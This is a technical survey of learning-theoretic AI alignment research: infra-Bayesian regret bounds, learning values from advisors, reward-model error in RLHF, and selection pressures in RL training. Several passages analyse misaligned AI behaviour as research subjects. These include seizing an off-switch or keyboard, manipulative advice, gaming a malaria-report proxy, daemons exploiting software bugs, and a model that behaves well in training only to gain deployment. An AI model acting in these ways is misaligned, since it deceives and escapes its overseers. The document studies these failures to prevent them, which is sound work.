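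A generalization of the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure of difficulty in online learning, determines the exact number of mistakes. It is the largest number an adversary can force with a tree of questions in which each question depends on the earlier answers. Partial hypotheses can lead to many more mistakes. In the classical theory, a learner with 1,024 hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. With a row of 1,024 lamps, an adversary with about a million rounds can force 1,023 mistakes.

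Kosoy's algorithm for the $\sqrt N$ group gives each hypothesis a weight and increases it whenever, according to that hypothesis, the learner has been too cautious. The learner includes a label in its prediction if the hypotheses that allow it hold enough of the total weight. She also proved that the setting contains an older problem called apple tasting, in which a learner can discover whether an apple is good only by biting it. In both problems the learner gets no direct evidence that it has been too cautious.

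The classification is nearly tight, unlike the bounds for robust decision making. However, it concerns passive prediction and assumes that one of the partial hypotheses is true. Kosoy's early attempts to drop that assumption suggested that the classical methods don't carry over. She also leaves open the case where hypotheses predict sets of probability distributions. Solving it would bring the theory closer to infra-Bayesian agents.

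### Fast algorithms

Neither Imprecise UCB nor Estimations to Decisions came with a guarantee that it would run in reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret for a class of robust linear bandits. In these bandits, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the expected outcome.

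The learner represents its knowledge as an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it has accounted for so far. It plays the arm with the best worst-case reward given this knowledge, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is only logarithmic.

A first version repeats each arm for a fixed block of $n$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is $n+T/\sqrt n$. With the best $n$, this grows like $T^{2/3}$ and is about 20,000 for a million rounds. The improved version checks its evidence after every round and abandons an arm once the outcomes look surprising enough, which reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ result mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$ from their notes.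 Liu and colleagues also used GPT-6 for parts of the algorithm and analysis in their November result.

Under small extensions of the class, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, which theorists take to mean that no fast algorithm exists. One extension replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of observations. Others let the arms fill a general polytope or allow slightly more complicated equations. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class where finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning remains hard.

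The tractable class is therefore narrow. It excludes both of Kosoy's examples, since waiting times aren't linear in the durations of the lights and the patient's symptoms form a finite list. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so an algorithm might still handle many practical instances. For robust MDPs, designers must currently choose between V-OL, which is fast but has the $T^{2/3}$ rate, and $\sqrt T$ algorithms that are too slow to run on any but small problems.

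### Agents that never restart

In every bound described here that involves states, the environment restarts after $H$ steps. The agent can lose at most one episode's reward before the restart, so traps are ruled out by assumption. Treating an agent's whole life as a single episode wouldn't help, because $T$ would be 1 and the bounds would be larger than the total reward.

Restarts also let these agents avoid the infra-Bayesian update rule. The agent chooses a policy before each episode and follows it to the end, so it never has to revise a credal set partway through. Between episodes, it learns by comparing models with past outcomes, using a betting market or a set of plausible hypotheses.

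Aryal and colleagues built an agent that uses the update rule. It stores each belief as a finite list of extreme points, which is enough to calculate the belief's worst case exactly. In experiments with an uncertain bandit, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, and it chose one box in Newcomb's problem. But it handles only problems without states, and Aryal and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it.

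A regret bound for an agent that acts continuously, without restarts, would have to combine credal sets with some assumption about traps, such as access to an advisor or a known set of safe actions. The theorems about advisors assume that the agent's class contains the true environment or that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple known class, while the theorems about credal sets assume restarts. Neither set of theorems covers an AI system that learns on the job from people it can't fully model.

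## Whether a regret bound says anything about human values

The infra-Bayesian theorems take the reward as given. In Kosoy's traffic example, the agent knows that it should reduce waiting times and only has to learn how. An obvious objection to using regret bounds as a test of progress in alignment is that they measure how well an agent earns its reward, even if the reward is wrong. In that case, lower regret means that the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

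Suppose a designer's measure scores one action at 0.9 per round and another at 0.6, while their real worth to people is 0.2 and 0.6. A low-regret agent soon takes the first action almost every time. Over 10,000 rounds, people get about 4,000 less than the second action would have given them. If the agent had chosen at random, they would have got about 2,000 less.

In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* formalized a version of this problem, in which a sensor error or software bug can make a poor state look like the best one. Standard learning methods did badly even under strong simplifying assumptions. One remedy it examined was giving the agent richer data, such as observations of how people behave.

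### Learning the reward from an advisor

The objection doesn't apply to the guarantees Kosoy has in mind. In those, the agent has to learn the true reward from people, and its regret includes the reward it loses through mistakes about their values. Such a guarantee depends on how people convey what they want and on what the theorem assumes about them.

In 2018 she considered several ways to convey it. A person could enter a reward by hand, but few people could put a number on how well the world as a whole is going. The agent would also have an incentive to take over the keyboard, and if the goal were distant, the numbers might give the agent little information until the end. The person could instead demonstrate what they want by pursuing it while the agent watches.

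*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a guarantee for learning from demonstrations. As in Kosoy's later work on traps, the agent can delegate to an advisor, who in this paper knows both the environment and the reward. The agent sees the advisor's actions but no rewards. If the agent's hypothesis class is countable and contains the true hypothesis, some policy obtains nearly all the available value as the agent's lifetime grows.

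The advisor may make mistakes. One kind that qualifies is a "soft maximizer", which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Here $Q$ is the lifetime value still attainable after the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how rational the advisor is. Over a lifetime of $t$ steps, the agent delegates whenever acting alone would cost more than about $t^{-1/3}/\beta$. This happens about $t^{2/3}$ times, and each delegation costs about $1/\beta$ because the advisor is imperfect. The two sources of loss are then equal:

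$$\underbrace{t\times\frac{t^{-1/3}}{\beta}}_{\text{acting alone}}=\underbrace{t^{2/3}\times\frac{1}{\beta}}_{\text{delegating}}=\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}.$$

The losses vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. For a lifetime of a million steps, keeping each loss near 0.1 requires a $\beta$ of about 100,000. When two actions differ by a single step's reward, an advisor this rational picks the better one only 52% of the time. If the worse action would waste a ten-thousandth of the lifetime's value, the advisor takes it about once in 22,000 choices. If it would waste 1%, the advisor practically never takes it. The advisor can therefore make mistakes when little is at stake, but it has to be almost infallible about anything important, including consequences that are years away. Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistically strong.

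It also limits how far the agent can surpass the person. In Kosoy's example, someone declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for \$100 because they would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether the person fears losing, dislikes chess or doesn't want the money.

The theorem allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as manipulation by the agent. But the advisor must avoid these events as though the agent would act as harmfully as possible after one occurred, which Kosoy also considers much too strong an assumption. Her 2019 bound assumes only that the advisor never takes a catastrophic action and sometimes takes a good one. However, it also assumes the agent can observe its reward, so the result is about avoiding traps rather than learning values.

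### Letting people learn from the AI

People can often recognize a solution they couldn't have found. Kosoy's 2018 proposal, Learning by Teaching, uses this. A human operator acts in the world with advice from a human advisor, and the AI can watch them both or replace either one.

Suppose the operator has two diagrams of the same 50-node network, labelled differently, and wants to match up the nodes. There are about $3\times10^{64}$ possible matchings, but checking one takes at most 1,225 comparisons. If the operator keeps failing, an AI that only watches may never work out the task, but one that guesses the task and suggests a matching can see whether the operator uses it.

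This makes advice more informative than demonstration, as long as the operator can judge the advice. But people also follow flattering or frightening advice that does them no good, and an AI that treats every accepted suggestion as a success would learn to give more of it. Kosoy recognized that some advice might corrupt the operator irreversibly. As a safeguard, she proposed that the AI learn from the human advisor which kinds of advice are safe, but she gave no theorem for the protocol.

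### Rewards that nobody observes directly

People value some things that neither they nor the AI can observe directly. One of Kosoy's examples in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is the number of people who suffer from malaria. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of reported cases could succeed by closing the clinics that report them. She therefore defines reward on the hidden states of a world model, which observations reveal only in part.

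*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can't perceive its reward but can estimate it at any time by an experiment, which may be costly. In the malaria case, the experiment could be a household survey. Suppose an AI chooses between two health programmes in each of $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, each survey adds 1 to the loss, and $n$ surveys leave an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ in the comparison. Leaving out constants, the total loss is $n+T/\sqrt n$, as for Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm. With the best choice of $n$, this is about 20,000 and grows like $T^{2/3}$. If the AI could see the result of every round without a survey, the loss would be around $\sqrt T$, or 1,000.

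Partial monitoring, a branch of bandit theory, classifies problems of this kind when there are no states. Apart from trivial cases, regret grows like $\sqrt T$ if the agent learns enough from actions it would reasonably take anyway, like $T^{2/3}$ if it has to take worse actions to get the information it needs, and in proportion to $T$ if no action provides that information. When there are states, ruling out traps no longer ensures that a class is learnable. Kosoy listed a general theory as an open problem in 2023.

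These bounds assume that the experiment measures the right thing. If the survey teams never visit the worst-affected region, more surveys only make the AI more certain of a wrong answer. For human values, the experiment would usually involve asking a person questions, and the answers may be biased in ways nobody has measured.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's most complete proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, would infer a person's goals from the computation the person carries out. In 2023 she described it as informal and fairly speculative. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify the agents in it, pick out its user and infer the user's utility function. It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses. It would identify the user as the agent with which it had exchanged signals most directly when it started, perhaps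 because the two were alone in a room. It would pursue the goals the user had before the two interacted, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's goals.

The difficult step is inferring the utility function, since every policy maximizes at least one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued from this that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent values. Kosoy disagrees, because many of the possible explanations are contrived. She scores a goal by the length of the shortest program that would achieve it at least as well as the agent does, minus the length of the goal's description.

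Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 2,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 500,000 bits plays as well as a certain chess engine. The goal of winning then scores 498,000. The goal of making exactly the engine's moves takes about as many bits to describe as the engine itself, so it scores about zero.

This works best for agents that are already very good at getting what they want. Kosoy expects the inference to become exact only as an agent approaches perfection, when there is little left for an AI to improve. For an ordinary person, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more competently. She hopes the AI's greater computing power would be enough to outweigh these errors. Her conjecture that a perfect agent's utility function is essentially unique turned out to be false as stated, though other versions might be true.

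An alignment theorem for this protocol would show that the AI approximately maximizes the user's expected utility, judged by the user's own beliefs. This is a sensible definition of alignment because a rational user would choose to run such an AI. The AI could still become better informed than the user by gathering new evidence. But the theorem would depend on another conjecture, that an AI and a user who start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence will reach similar conclusions.

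The underlying theory also had trouble representing a wish that some computation not happen, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. Kosoy later reported a proposed solution. For now, the proposal makes clear what someone would have to prove but does not include a proof.

### When an accurate reward model misleads

Other theorists study methods that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the AI to produce responses that the model scores highly. One might expect a more accurate reward model to produce a better AI.

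*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, proves that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, the resulting policy has low regret even in the worst case. It also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a model with that error leads to a policy with high regret.

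A single prompt with 1,000 equally common responses shows how both statements can hold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best response is worth 0.9. The reward model is exactly right about 999 responses but gives a score of 1 to a response that is worthless. Its average error is only 0.001, yet an AI that maximizes the score picks the worthless response every time, for a regret of 0.9. In this simple case, if $\varepsilon$ is the average error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarest response in the data, then

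$$\mathrm{Reg}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

Keeping regret below 0.1 therefore requires an average error below 0.0001. That might be feasible for 1,000 responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. No dataset could cover them all, and optimization tends to select responses the model gets wrong.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original AI, whose behaviour is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ and learned reward $\hat r$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

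$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the worthless response has a score of 1 and an original probability of 0.1%, while the others all score 0.5. Its probability rises to 1.2% with $\lambda=0.2$, to 13% with $\lambda=0.1$, and to 96% with $\lambda=0.05$. A strong penalty limits this rise, but it would limit the rise of a rare response that deserved a score of 1 by the same amount. The ICML paper proves that the mismatch between error and regret can persist under such penalties.

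*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls for regret bounds in terms of reward error and asks whether RLHF would reach a good reward function if it ran forever. The second question is harder to answer because the error in these theorems is the distance from the true reward, and developers can measure only the distance from people's ratings.

### Choosing well without learning the standard

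Hanneke and colleagues study a system that only selects among an AI's responses, without changing the AI. The candidates come from the same source as the training examples, which removes the distribution shift behind the ICML result. A class of reward functions is learnable only if its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the class can produce every combination of labels that marks one response in each pair good and the other bad.

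Pairs matter because the system can choose well without learning the reward function. Suppose a reader accepts any summary up to a maximum length that varies unpredictably between documents. The system can't learn the limit for a new document from feedback on others. But if exactly one of two summaries is acceptable, it must be the shorter one. No pair can be labelled both ways, so the alignment dimension is zero. A system that always picks the shortest candidate succeeds whenever any candidate is acceptable.

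In general, the system learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates. If it always picks a good response over a bad one, a good response can lose only to another good one, so the winner is good if any candidate is. This holds no matter which response it picks when both are good or both are bad.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class and that every training label agrees with it. Hanneke and colleagues point out that their setting matches training with rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, where these assumptions are often reasonable. With human raters, the theorem guarantees only that the system will learn what the raters approve of.

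If a tenth of an AI's responses are good, 47 candidates are enough for a 99% chance of at least one good response. But if 2% of its responses are false and persuasive enough to win approval, the chance of getting at least one of those rises from 2% with a single response to 61% with 47. Nothing in the theorem requires the system to avoid such a response, because it counts as good by the raters' standard.

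### Many requirements instead of one goal

A designer who can't write down the whole goal may still be able to write down many parts of it. *Alignment via Generalization*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, uses the example of self-driving cars. A car that learns to imitate human drivers will copy their habit of rolling through stop signs. It may also improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more precisely while getting worse at rare hazards. If a new model scores 0.01 better in ordinary moments and 10 worse in a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 moments, its average still improves by about 0.0099.

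Their framework, Aligned-PAC, replaces the average with a distribution $\mathcal T$ over requirements, or proxies, each with its own loss function $\ell$, situations $\mathcal D$ and threshold $\tau$. The learner looks for a system $h$ that minimizes the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big].$$

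Once the car imitates well enough, better imitation earns it nothing and can't make up for failing the hazard requirement.

The first theorem is about testing a finished system. It averages the squared amount by which the system exceeds each threshold, and defines the mis-alignment gap as that average over all requirements minus the average over the training ones. To estimate the gap to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

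$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

new requirements and test the system on $\lceil1/\varepsilon\rceil$ examples of each, with the same amount of testing on the training requirements. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, that comes to 14,023 new requirements and about 561,000 examples. A second estimator reduces the number of examples from order $1/\varepsilon^3$ to order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

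The result holds however the system was trained, which is a strength. But an error of 0.05 allows the system to fail completely on one requirement in 20, and reducing the error to one in 1,000 would take about 35 million new requirements. A simpler test needs far fewer requirements if the system is nearly perfect. If it passes all of 3,000 randomly drawn requirements, testers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000, provided they can be sure of each pass.

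The proxy complexity is the number of requirements a learner must train on before its success extends to new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when learning will generalize in this way. They also leave it to people to choose requirements that capture their own intentions. A requirement that nobody thought of has probability zero under $\mathcal T$, so sampling will never reveal that the system violates it.

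*Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for more than good average performance because an average-case regret bound permits individual errors. It also notes that some proposed oversight methods ensure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in 10,000, a million high-stakes decisions would include about 100 errors. AISI asks whether an overseer could decline to judge unsafe questions while keeping the human's total regret bounded. Abstaining, however, removes the hardest cases from the training data.

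### Different values behind the same feedback

Regret bounds can't establish that feedback reflects values. In the drinks example, the assistant gets the same answers from a user who wants tea and from one who is too polite to ask for coffee. If the hypothesis class contains both users, the assistant's regret is at least 500 for one of them, no matter how many questions it asks. This is the two-button problem with the user's values in place of the buttons.

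A theorem can give a useful guarantee here only by excluding one of the possibilities. Kosoy's 2017 theorem does this by assuming that the advisor's most likely action is the best one, and Hanneke and colleagues by assuming that every label is correct. Both are assumptions about people, and evidence for them has to come from outside the theorems.

Preferences may also differ from values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists, as one of the assumptions behind current approaches, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. A smoker may prefer a cigarette every evening and wish they didn't, and a complete record of their choices wouldn't settle whether an AI should serve the preference or the wish.

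Kosoy answers such doubts by arguing that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes people have more or less well-defined values. She compares values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison is a fair defence of treating values as real but approximate. However, nobody has a margin of error for a person's values like the one astronomers can estimate for the sun's centre of mass.

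Some assumptions about people are easier to test. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that one of Kosoy's delegative schemes needs people to give well-calibrated estimates of success. Researchers could test this by recording whether plans that someone gives a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. This test works only for plans whose success people can recognize afterwards, and it becomes less useful as an AI's plans get harder for people to judge.

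## Whether the bounds apply to AI systems that are actually trained

A regret bound is a theorem about an algorithm that someone has written out in full. Kosoy's delegating agent, for example, keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and follows fixed rules about when to ask its advisor. Developers of large AI models write out much less of the final system. They choose a neural network and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs score well. If the finished network has goals, they emerge from this training, and nobody can find them by reading the code.

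Some of the theory still applies to trained systems. The lower bounds in the examples of the two buttons, the password and the drinks hold for every policy, including one that a neural network computes. For example, no amount of training on the polite user's answers can reveal what that user wants. The upper bounds, which limit regret, hold only for the algorithms in the proofs. To apply one to a trained network, a theorist would have to prove that the network satisfies it too.

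### Byrnes's doubts

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes questioned in 2021 whether this was feasible. He described Kosoy's approach as starting from properties that would make an AI safe, then looking for algorithms that provably have them. The proofs needn't address any particular danger. For example, if a bound shows that an AI will score almost as well as possible on an objective that captures what the user wants, it rules out the AI seizing control of its off-switch, because an AI that did so would score badly. Byrnes couldn't point to a flaw in the argument, but he found it suspiciously easy, because getting any realistic algorithm to accept being switched off seemed to him very hard.

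He tested the approach on Kosoy's proposal for Hippocratic Timeline-Driven Learning, in which an AI and a person share a keyboard. The person regularly estimates their chances of succeeding or failing by various dates without further help. The AI learns to predict what the person would type and how they would later judge the results. It might then sample five courses of action the person could have taken over the next hour and carry out the most promising. If the person has a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake in that hour, the chance that at least one of the five contains such a mistake is about 4.9%. The AI's choice is therefore at most about five times as risky as the person's. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

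Byrnes accepted that this would be safe if the predictions were accurate enough, but he had doubts about the predictor. To foresee where a person's original idea will lead, the AI must already have had the idea. He thought inventing concepts requires a kind of reinforcement learning on thoughts, in which a system tries out ideas and keeps the rewarding ones, as human brains do. Such a system would pursue a goal, perhaps a better understanding of its subject, and staying switched on would help it reach it. An agent that only reweights a list of hypotheses doesn't have this problem, but Byrnes expected agents of that kind to remain far below human ability.

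He rated his confidence as low. Since then, developers have built the strongest reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to long chains of written reasoning, which is closer to his picture than to an explicit list of hypotheses.

Kosoy had considered a similar danger in 2018 from what she called "daemons", intelligent agents that arise inside an AI's reasoning. If a daemon acts through the AI's normal outputs, the harm it does counts as regret, so a strong enough bound rules it out. But a daemon might also exploit a bug in the operating system, and a bound on the intended outputs doesn't cover that. Kosoy suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, though this would make the AI far slower.

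Kosoy and Byrnes could both be right. A bound that covered both training and deployment would make the network's inner workings irrelevant, as Kosoy's approach assumes, but proving such a bound may be impossible without analysing those workings. A bound on training alone wouldn't be enough. A model could earn the highest reward in a million training episodes because it wants to be deployed, then pursue something else once deployed, and its training regret would still be zero.

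### A prior nobody can write down

Byrnes suggested that Bayesian agents might serve as a benchmark for other algorithms, even if nobody ever built one. Kosoy made the stronger claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm worth calling reasonable must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She added that deep reinforcement learning meets this condition, although theorists can't yet describe the prior or the rate at which regret vanishes. As a lead, she cited a proof that a trained three-layer network can match anything a similar network with sufficiently smooth activations could express.

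*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says it is plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are already learning algorithms for the prior it seeks. That prior would favour simple hypotheses, include sophisticated models of the real world, and still allow efficient planning and learning. The agenda gives research on deep learning a lower priority because many academics already work on it and because breakthroughs could make AI more capable as well as safer.

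Without the word "natural", her reply to Byrnes would be empty, because every program has no regret under some prior. For example, a program that always pulls the left lever has no regret under a prior that includes only worlds where the left lever is best. "Natural" excludes priors built around the algorithm's own behaviour. Her claim is then that an algorithm succeeds across many tasks because those tasks share some regularity with a reasonably short description. This could be false, since a network's abilities might be a patchwork that no short description fits.

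Even if the claim is true, a designer can't use it alone to predict how a system will perform. The limit on the system's regret in the actual world depends on the prior probability of that world. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and regret per step averages 0.0001 over the prior, a prior probability of 1% limits regret per step to 0.01. With a probability of one in a million, the limit is 100, which is useless because regret per step can't exceed 1. A designer who doesn't know the prior can't tell which case applies. For now, Kosoy's reply is a conjecture about what deep learning theory will find, and it can't support a guarantee.

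*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a possible way to make it more specific. The paper connects regret to the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a solution's complexity from singular learning theory, which studies models such as neural networks where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In that theory, a Bayesian learner with $n$ data points tends to prefer the solution with the lowest value of

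$$nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ is its LLC. As an illustration, put regret in place of loss and compare a simple policy, with a regret of 0.1 and an LLC of 5, with a complex one that has a regret of 0.01 and an LLC of 50. The simple policy wins until about 4,200 data points, after which the complex one does.

The paper therefore predicts that training will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a gridworld, a small test environment made of squares, regret fell sharply as the LLC rose. The LLC depends on the network as well as the task, so measuring it gives some idea of which policies a network's implicit prior favours. The theory describes the order in which policies appear during training, but it doesn't bound regret in situations that training left out.

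### Two levels of feasibility

Kosoy's programme puts practical algorithms last. In 2018 she called an algorithm weakly feasible if its running time grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses, and strongly feasible if it runs in polynomial time even on the full hypothesis space, which is usually exponentially larger. There are $2^{100}$ possible descriptions of 100 bits. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, while an algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the description length would need about a million steps.

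She would study the limits set by information first, then weak feasibility, then strong feasibility. This order makes sense because no algorithm can succeed without enough information, and there is no point in speeding up a protocol that can't work. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 general algorithm, which has no guarantee of running in a reasonable time, belongs to the first stage.

The later stages may be impossible. Kosoy asks only that a solution look practical if researchers are allowed "miracles" like deep learning, which often succeeds on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But if a network learned to imitate an intractable algorithm, the theorem about that algorithm wouldn't automatically apply to the network. Someone would still have to show that the imitation was accurate, including in untested situations.

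Strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees exist only for narrow classes, such as MDPs with few states. A world of 100 objects, each with 10 possible states, has $10^{100}$ states, so a useful algorithm has to exploit the way the world divides into parts. One of Kosoy's candidates is a language called compositional polytope-MDPs, which builds large models from parts that don't interact and from processes on different timescales. Given a description in this language, an agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. In 2023 she listed regret bounds for learning such descriptions as future work.

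### Planning with one attempt

With traps, Bayes-optimal planning is not even weakly feasible unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. A small example shows why. An agent walks through 50 rooms and chooses the left or right door in each. Under each of its 200 equally likely hypotheses, three doors in different rooms lead to a reward of 1 forever. Every other door leads to the next room, and after the last room the reward is 0 forever.

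Until the agent succeeds, it sees the same thing under every remaining hypothesis, so its plan is a list of 50 doors. The plan's value is the share of hypotheses for which the list contains at least one of the three named doors. Finding the best list is maximum 3-satisfiability, which is NP-hard. Tossing a coin in each room succeeds with probability 7/8, and Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction of the best possible value is also NP-hard.

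The planning problem is hard only because the agent has a single attempt. If it could return to the first room after failing, it would need at most two attempts. It could take every left door the first time and every right door the second, because if none of the three named doors is on the left, all of them are on the right.

Kosoy proposed studying how close to optimal an efficient planner can get. Her models for such results were the PCP theorem, on which Håstad's proof builds, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, as Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its AI models.

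The proof affects a version of the example in which each hypothesis names only two doors. An efficient algorithm can guarantee about 94.0% of the best possible value. Without the conjecture, theorists could show NP-hardness only for guarantees above about 95.5%, and the proof lowers that threshold to about 94.0%. These limits apply to neural networks as much as to any other efficient method, but only on the hardest instances.

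Kosoy's own question is broader, because it covers priors over small MDPs in general, where the best achievable fraction may be much lower. She also asked whether exact Bayesian planning is harder than the problems in NP. If it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, she would consider an optimal approximation result much less likely.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

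In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Their agent chooses from a fixed list of policies, some of them randomized. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every extreme point of its belief and picks the one with the highest worst-case expected reward. When its belief had only one extreme point, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems, as the theory requires.

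In one experiment, an opponent could reset the arms' payout probabilities every round, within a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, so it could fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round. An agent that always pulled the first arm could fall short by up to 0.5. However, Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm.

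The main comparison used a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was which, but planned for the worst case on whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to both. Some always took the action that looked best (greedy), while others used Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling).

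| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

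The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that gave a 1% probability to something true 99% of the time. It did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and its median regret in mostly safe worlds was about 100 times higher. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100 and never learned that the world was safe.

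A Bayesian agent can avoid the trap without being very cautious. If it assigns probability $\alpha$ to the world being risky, the better arm is worth $0.7-10\alpha$ per pull, so a greedy agent that knows which arm is which avoids the trap whenever $\alpha$ is above 4%. The Bayesian's hypotheses also included the true world. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a very bad prior, whereas infra-Bayesianism is mainly for cases where no hypothesis is fully correct.

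For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put \$1 in the open box, and put \$10 in the closed box only if the predictor expected the agent to take just that box. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking only the closed box is worth $10\alpha$ dollars on average, and taking both is worth $11-10\alpha$. Taking one box is better when the accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched from two boxes to one at that accuracy. But it had nothing to learn, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking one box when the accuracy is above 0.55.

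The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and problems without states. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly, and they leave open how to combine the method with neural networks.

### What training selects for

Other researchers have started from the training methods developers use and asked what kind of model those methods produce. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of which pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

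A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if $z$ measures a trait and $w$ is the reward, one round of selection changes the average trait by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a boastful tone. The boastful answers are correct 60% of the time and the others 50%, and the reward depends only on correctness. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, one round raises the boastful share to about 23%. After 20 rounds with the same success rates, it is about 91%. In a toy model, the paper confirmed that traits correlated with reward spread this way without being part of the reward, while a trait that no response displayed could not spread.

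The developers of the Beam model used a similar idea to make predictions before reinforcement learning began. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they trained with GRPO, a method that compares each response with others to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of responses and its rewards are $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, its average advantage over the whole group is $(1-\pi)g$. Each batch then strengthens it in proportion to

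$$\pi(1-\pi)g.$$

Training reinforces a behaviour present in half the responses about 25 times as strongly as an equally advantageous one present in 1%. The developers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs and found that predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward.

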